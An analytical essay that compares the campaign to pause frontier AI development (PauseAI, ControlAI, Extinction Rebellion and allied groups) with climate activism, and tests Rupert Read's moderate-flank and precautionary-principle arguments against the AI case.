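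Felix De Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, began his career in environmental policy and draws on it in his advice to AI campaigners. He argues that they shouldn't trust the industry or let it set the narrative. He cites Exxon, which knowingly lied about fossil fuels, and complains that some people in AI safety still think of certain AI companies as the good guys. His colleagues in London were less wary, since their main demand was a promise from the companies' own chief executives. Climate change has also become polarised between the parties in America, and De Simone wants AI campaigners to avoid this "at all costs".

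Gail Bradbrook, another co-founder of XR, also distrusts the industry but draws a more radical conclusion. In *The messy landscape of artificial intelligence ethics and risk*, Bradbrook (2024) calls a pause sensible and consistent with the precautionary principle, the rule that a lack of proof of harm is no reason to go ahead when the harm could be ruinous. But she suspects that technology billionaires may be encouraging panic about AI so they can write the regulations themselves. She tells activists not to "hold back on civil disobedience", citing forty years of environmentalism as proof that it works.

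Her note is an odd guide for a pause campaign. She regards reformist agendas as dangerous in present conditions, which would rule out most of what PauseAI and ControlAI do. She also encourages technologists who serve liberation movements in the global south not to hold back on development, because bad actors won't. AI companies make much the same argument for racing each other. The evidence on civil disobedience from studies of climate protest is also more mixed than she suggests.

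*Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by someone who has spent most of their career on climate, is more cautious about what carries over. One of its lessons is that climate campaigners relied too much on facts and fear, and reached people only when they talked about everyday life. The essay cites a survey by the AI company Anthropic in which 64% of respondents were concerned about job losses and 27% about AI going rogue, the lowest figure for any concern. It also argues that campaigners were wrong to treat adaptation as surrender, a view Read shares, and that a crisis rarely produces change by itself because people lose interest unless a movement keeps up the pressure.

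PauseAI seems to have adopted some of this. One of its 2026 campaigns had the slogan "AI is not just coming for your job" and used unemployment to start a conversation about extinction. Da Rui and Fournes also expect to grow faster once people see a pause as protecting them, and not only future generations. They believe a sudden event could make a treaty possible, but only if the movement already exists when it happens.

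Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, thinks his task is easier than that of climate campaigners. "We are not asking people to stop using energy," he says in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026). He says the campaign is only asking companies not to develop the next generation of AI. The climate essay also argues that a handful of companies and a dozen or so states should be easier to deal with than billions of emitters, but that AI's promised benefits make restraint harder to sell, since nobody ever claimed that fossil fuels would cure cancer. This last point seems doubtful, because fossil fuels heat people's homes now, and people usually mind losing what they have more than going without something they have been promised.

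### The case against a mass movement

In the September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht argues that AI safety is a bad subject for a popular movement. Useful policies change as the technology does, but a movement commits its members to particular demands and treats any change as betrayal. If activists had rallied around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, their demand would have been unworkable two years later. Leicht adds that the movement could not tell whether it was succeeding, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits.

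Leicht therefore expects other causes to take over, because people who join out of anger at technology companies, or worry about jobs or the environment, will find those causes more satisfying than a technical argument about losing control of AI. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, objects to alliances with wider anti-AI groups for a similar reason. He told Transformer that passionate people with "a really bad and possibly counterproductive understanding of the situation" would overwhelm the safety campaigners. His example was concern about data centres' water use, which was common on the London march about three months later.

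Rogers replies that experts underestimate how well the public can follow complicated subjects, and that some of them are rude about it. De Simone says PauseAI US will take anyone who supports its solution, whatever their reasons. PauseAI protects itself mainly by having its national groups sign a charter and use its name under a licence that the central body can revoke. XR had no such procedure when a few members climbed onto a train at Canning Town.

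These rules can stop a local group from changing its message, but they can't stop members from caring about something else. In a comment on da Rui and Fournes's appeal, a founding director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances, but said the group works to keep extinction at the centre of what it tells politicians. That may be enough while a few committed people do the talking, but keeping the focus on extinction would be harder with a hundred times as many members.

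Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, rejects Leicht's premise. In Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that whichever organised groups take part will shape the result, so safety campaigners' concerns will be left out if they stay away. This is a good reason to organise, but Leicht also accepts some organising. He favours narrow groups for artists, workers or young people, which could support particular bills without involving the whole field in their disputes.

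Leicht also worries that once funders are known to be building a movement, opponents can dismiss all public concern about AI as manufactured. Politicians take spontaneous concern seriously, and he credits it with helping to persuade 99 senators to reject a ban on state AI laws in 2025. But the industry has the same problem on a larger scale. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, has reported raising more than $75 million, over a hundred times what PauseAI had spent by mid-2026.

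His warning about fringe protesters has held up better. He accepts the research on radical flanks, but points out that moderates benefit only when the public can tell them from the radicals. Few people know one AI safety group from another, and some of the groups share funders. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after a threat it linked to a member of Stop AI. Stop AI alleged that the man had renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague. It denounced him and alerted the authorities. PauseAI US said it had never worked with Stop AI, but it had organised a protest with the same man in 2024.

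On 10 April 2026, someone threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The man police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Transformer's article argues that decades of climate activism have not produced the attacks on oil executives that one might have expected, and that organising may give angry people something better to do. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because some AI campaigners think they have very little time. Laiba Rehman, a PauseAI volunteer in Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, believes extinction could come within two years and has put her degree on hold. She responded peacefully, as nearly all such people do, by helping to organise a protest, but a movement cannot control who hears its message.

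### Consensus and the Statement on Superintelligence

Climate protesters could point to decades of agreed science. The climate essay notes that AI safety campaigners are still building such a consensus and may not have time to finish. Miller claimed in PauseAI's press release that there was already "scientific consensus" that superintelligent systems could have catastrophic consequences. The consensus Miller describes concerns a possibility, whereas climate scientists agree about warming they have measured and its causes. Under the precautionary principle, a serious possibility may be enough to justify action, but politicians will probably still find it easier to act on a measurement.

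The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose open letter of March 2023 had inspired PauseAI's central demand, published the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The requirement for consensus reverses the objection, because disagreement among experts would then be a reason to wait.

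The statement also had the kind of cross-party support that De Simone had in mind for the movement. Its signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. The institute released a poll of 2,000 American adults alongside the statement. About 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed, and only 5% favoured fast, unregulated development.

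The institute was campaigning for this result, and people can agree with a statement without caring much about it. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk came last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Signing also committed Bannon and Rice to very little. Getting their supporters to march together would be a much better test.

### Autumn 2026

The public mood in Britain changed suddenly in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned, warning that AI could soon wipe out humanity, and news outlets ran stories about AI agents hacking companies. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK within days. On 21 November about 1,000 people marched from the BBC to Downing Street to demand a pause, most of them young, according to CiudadCCS's *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*.

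That was more than three times the February turnout and about the size of XR's first public protest in 2018, which PauseAI had taken three and a half years to match. The crowd was at most a twentieth of the number who signed up in September, even though nobody was asking the marchers to risk arrest. People may need more than alarm to make them protest. According to *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, virtually everyone at that protest knew someone else who was going. Da Rui and Fournes cite similar findings about the American civil rights movement, where personal ties predicted participation better than strength of conviction did.

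In America, established organisations began to bring their own members. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists the partners for a day of protest on 20 October, including a nurses' union and three environmental groups (the Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders and Food & Water Watch). KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) reports that activists rallied outside OpenAI's headquarters that day. This is much closer to the broad coalition Rogers and McCoy want. But many of the partners, such as the Women's March and Gen-Z for Change, are on the left, and there is no comparable list from the right. The movement may be growing in the way most likely to cause the polarisation De Simone fears.

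In London the February partners held separate marches. On 5 December, two weeks after PauseAI's march, Pull the Plug and XR led hundreds of people over the same route behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026). They wanted state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres. Pull the Plug's invitation, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, lists misinformation, surveillance, stolen copyright and damage to the environment, but does not mention extinction. It also offers marchers a choice of blocs, including climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+ and trade union blocs. The separate marches don't necessarily mean the groups had quarrelled, and Pull the Plug had invited anyone concerned about AI. But if the two groups had found the single goal that Rogers recommends, they would have had good reason to march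 for it on the same day.

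## Read on AI, and whether the argument carries over

Read set out his view of AI on 24 September 2024, in the last keynote of *AI and the Planet in Crisis*, a two-day University of Vienna conference. (The programme lists the talk as online.) In the abstract, *What is to be done?*, he calls it "very doubtful", on philosophical and ecological grounds, that anyone will create a genuine superintelligence. He doesn't think existing systems deserve to be called artificial intelligence, because they have less purpose of their own than an amoeba. He still thinks they could destroy humanity, or at least greatly diminish it.

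Read fears that AI will speed up crises already under way. It could spread disinformation, deepen polarisation, make an accidental nuclear war or a complete financial meltdown more likely, and help people make dangerous organisms. He also worries about personalised deepfakes and a slow wearing down of human relationships. He calls this kind of AI "Stupid AI" and thinks it is dangerous because it has no real understanding of the world it affects. He believes people exaggerate the risk that AI will consciously drive such crises and underrate the risk from those who gain money and power from AI.

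Read suggests two responses. One is political, since he regards it as insane to leave AI largely unregulated. The other is to adapt, as he recommends for the climate, by building more local ways of life that might outlast the present civilisation. This would help with some dangers. A town that grows some of its own food is better placed in a financial collapse, and neighbours who know each other are harder to fool with a faked video. But these measures offer little protection against an engineered pandemic and none against extinction, so the worst outcomes are left to the political response, which Read describes in little detail. He does not appear to have published anything about the campaigns to pause AI.

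He had been more dismissive two years earlier. *Earth vs. Futurism* (2022), an essay that Resilience republished the day before OpenAI released ChatGPT, attacks longtermism, the view that making the far future go well is a key moral priority. Read listed superintelligence among the longtermists' "speculative threats" and complained that talk of a robot takeover drew attention away from the climate. By 2024 he saw dangers in AI that did not require a takeover. Resilience has since published *Why artificial intelligence must be stopped now* (2026), which also makes its case without relying on a takeover. It objects that people are already handing control of finance, warfare, medicine and agriculture to algorithms with no moral capacity.

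### Purposes and abilities

Read's remark about the amoeba concerns what it means to have a purpose. An amoeba keeps itself alive, whereas a language model does what its training and its users have set it to do. Read may well be right, and no test score could refute him, but the point has little bearing on how dangerous AI is. A chess program has no desire to win and still beats every human player. Campaigners for a pause define superintelligence by its abilities, and a system could have those without any purposes of its own. It could also pursue a goal someone gave it in ways nobody wanted. So Read may be disputing a claim that the campaigners don't make.

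Read's empirical claims have a mixed record. He was right that AI had "fantastic and accelerating digital power". But he also said that it had no grip on physical reality and no prospect of gaining any until researchers dropped their obsession with large language models. Researchers kept developing these models, which became much more capable. In February 2026 *AI 157 Burn the Boats*, a weekly round-up of AI news, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of the software tasks that would take a skilled person 14.5 hours, as measured by the evaluation group METR, and stronger models have followed.

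Banks, hospitals and power grids run on software, so the distinction between software and the physical world is not very reassuring. If anything, Read's list of dangers looks more serious now, because a system that can do a day or two of skilled work is more useful to a criminal than one that mostly hallucinates. His doubts about superintelligence look weaker. In November 2026 Meta's chief warned that superintelligence "is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026). Company bosses have reasons to promote their products, but rapid progress makes the claim harder to dismiss than it was in 2024.

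### Precaution without a forecast

Read's earlier work on the precautionary principle lets him argue for restraint without settling whether superintelligence is coming. In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) defend a strict version of the principle, but only for risks of ruin, meaning harm that is both system-wide and irreversible, such as human extinction. When an action carries a suspected risk of ruin, the burden of proof is on the people proposing it, who must show with near-certainty that it is safe.

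They argue that even a small risk of ruin becomes a near certainty if it is taken enough times. If an action has a probability *p* of causing ruin each time, the chance of ruin after *n* independent repetitions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which approaches 1 as *n* grows. A risk of one in ten thousand becomes about 63% after ten thousand repetitions. They also argue that ruin does infinite harm because it lasts forever. Multiplying infinite harm by any probability above zero still gives infinite expected harm, which no finite benefit can outweigh. They add that we can't wait for evidence, because by the time it arrives the ruin has happened.

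The argument from repetition fits AI fairly well. Companies keep releasing more capable models, and surviving one release does not make the next one safe. But if safety research reduced the risk quickly enough from one model to the next, the total probability of catastrophe could stay well below 1.

The argument from infinite harm can be used against almost any policy, because with some imagination one can find a way for the policy to lead to extinction. Even a pause on AI might delay the vaccine for some future plague, so both pausing and continuing would carry a risk of infinite harm. Taleb and colleagues try to avoid this problem by counting only "genuine" risks and by asking whether harm could spread through a connected system. On this basis they treat nuclear power as a limited and fairly well understood danger but want severe limits on genetically modified crops. Someone could accept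 the principle and reach the opposite conclusion in both cases, so a lot still depends on judgement.

The philosopher Huw Price's *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) offers a rule that is easier to defend. The worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Price thinks that even well-qualified commentators on AI have overlooked this. The rule doesn't rely on infinities, and it counts against Read's treatment of superintelligence as a distraction. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Even if that figure is fifty times too high, the chance of extinction is still 1%, and few people would board an airliner with a 1% chance of crashing.

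Read himself supplied the premise for this criticism. In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, he and Émile Torres write that precaution means giving more weight to what people don't know than to what they know. In *Activism*, an interview with Read, the podcaster Rachel Donald noticed that his work on precaution applies to AI as well as to the climate.

But precaution covers only part of his list. Disinformation and polarisation are serious, but societies can recover from them, so by the 2014 paper's standards governments should use ordinary cost-benefit analysis to deal with them. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics might be ruinous, but governments could reduce those risks without a pause by keeping AI out of nuclear command and controlling who can order synthetic DNA. The case for a pause is stronger if nobody can prevent the dangerous uses without restricting the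 models themselves. That seems likely for biology, where the knowledge that helps a vaccine researcher can also help someone making a biological weapon.

### The five premises applied to AI

Read has not applied his 2021 argument for a moderate flank to AI. The verdicts that follow are not his, and he might reject some of them.

The argument starts from a radical flank that opened the debate and then reached the limit of what it could achieve. This premise fails for AI, where respectable people opened the debate. Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reported more than 1,100 early signatures on the Future of Life Institute's open letter, including those of Price and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Hundreds of scientists and industry leaders then signed a statement on the risk of extinction, which Barten and Meindertsma say the UN secretary-general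 and the British prime minister echoed. Meindertsma credited the experts, although he founded PauseAI and had good reason to credit protesters.

Lobbying has also worked without much help from disruption. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, reports that ControlAI briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in just over a year, and that 112 supported its campaign for binding regulation. In experiments by Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, radical aims without radical tactics did almost nothing for the moderates. This suggests that writers such as Nate Soares, who has kept warning of extinction, give moderates little help, even if their aims could make them a radical flank.

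A debate that experts start can also fade. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) recalls that more than 30,000 people signed the pause letter, and that everyone then started using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. In September an insider, Coxon, revived public alarm by resigning. The AI groups are still too small for anyone to tell whether they have a ceiling.

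Read also argued that climate policy needs broad consent because it changes how nearly everyone lives. That premise is weaker for AI. Irving told Tom Reed in an interview that fewer than ten people, mainly the heads of AI companies and of a few governments, could probably slow AI down if they agreed to. But he added that the company heads are interested only in steps that others take too. If so, governments will have to make them stop, and will need enough public support to keep a pause going through several elections. That requires many sympathetic voters, but much less than a mass movement.

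How much consent is needed also depends on the demand. A halt to new models would leave people with the ones they already use. Removing algorithms from finance, medicine and farming, which the Resilience article's complaint implies, would disrupt daily life about as much as climate policy does.

AI campaigners often have their own interests at stake, so the claim that campaigners act mostly for other people, and that few will therefore risk arrest, largely fails. Illustrators who march against AI are defending their incomes, villagers who oppose a data centre are defending their water supply, and people who fear extinction fear for their own lives. AI campaigners can therefore appeal to self-interest more easily than climate campaigners could in 2021.

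The trouble with appealing to self-interest is that governments can satisfy it with limited concessions. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, by March 2026 Donald Trump had embraced some regulation that addressed the public's most pressing concerns, such as child safety and electricity bills, while still pursuing American dominance through rapid AI development. This might reasonably please a worried parent, but it would do nothing to slow the race to superintelligence.

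Read's warning about entry conditions holds for AI activism. In *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a first-time protester who thinks superintelligence could arrive within five years describes mixed feelings about the joint London march. A moderate flank would need newcomers like this. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, the historian Rutger Bregman argues that AI denial is now a problem on the left, as climate denial once was on the right. If he is correct, a movement that expects its members to be left-wing will be recruiting among the people least inclined to believe that AI is powerful.

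Read has come close to imposing a condition of his own. In 2021 he wrote that climate breakdown would sweep aside all other movements or make them irrelevant unless people took it far more seriously. In *Is “longtermism” the cure or the sickness?* he called for a "wide coalition" on climate and ecology, but suggested that an extreme form of longtermism might become the greatest existential risk of all. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years could say that AI will make the climate movement irrelevant, and the two would struggle to share a platform.

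Other climate writers have not asked people to choose. In September 2026, the journalist Andy Revkin told readers of *Sustain What* to "dig in" on AI whatever their main concern was. In *A human environmentalism*, the campaigner Bill McKibben (2026) still considers the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat, but he combines data centres, jobs, extinction and the loss of human meaning in one case for shutting AI down.

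AI campaigners would find it harder to drop the entry conditions, though. A climate group can stay silent about open borders and still agree that it wants emissions to fall, but AI campaigners disagree about what they want to stop. A data centre that recycled its water would satisfy some of them but not those who fear extinction.

Read's last premise was that most people can do something useful at work, as parents or in their local community. For AI, this is true of a few people and less true of everyone else. Staff at the leading companies have the most leverage. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported in his newsletter that by late July 2026 about 1,337 of them, including senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, had asked the US government to help pace AI progress. This comes close to oil company staff asking for less drilling, the hard case for Read's workplace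 strategy. But they asked the government, and a strike would put more pressure on their employers. In a conversation for NonZero Newsletter (2026), the journalist Robert Wright and Holly Elmore of PauseAI US discussed whether the staff had asked for too little. The staff may also lose their leverage, since a walkout would do less damage to a company whose AI does most of its research.

Other professions have some power. *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis* (2025) urges language engineers to act as professionals who put the public good first. Lawyers can challenge planning decisions. Campaign against Climate Change's *AI and datacentres* describes how the campaign group Global Action Plan won a case against the government, which had approved a huge data centre in Buckinghamshire without properly considering its energy use. Parents can press schools and MPs. Read told Donald that few concerns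 are more mainstream than caring about one's children's future.

But there is no AI equivalent of insulating a loft, which cuts emissions slightly even if nobody else does it. A teacher who keeps chatbots out of the classroom may help the pupils, but won't delay the next model. Most people outside the companies can affect frontier AI only through politics, by voting, writing to an MP or joining a march, and some of that is the activism Read hoped they wouldn't have to do.
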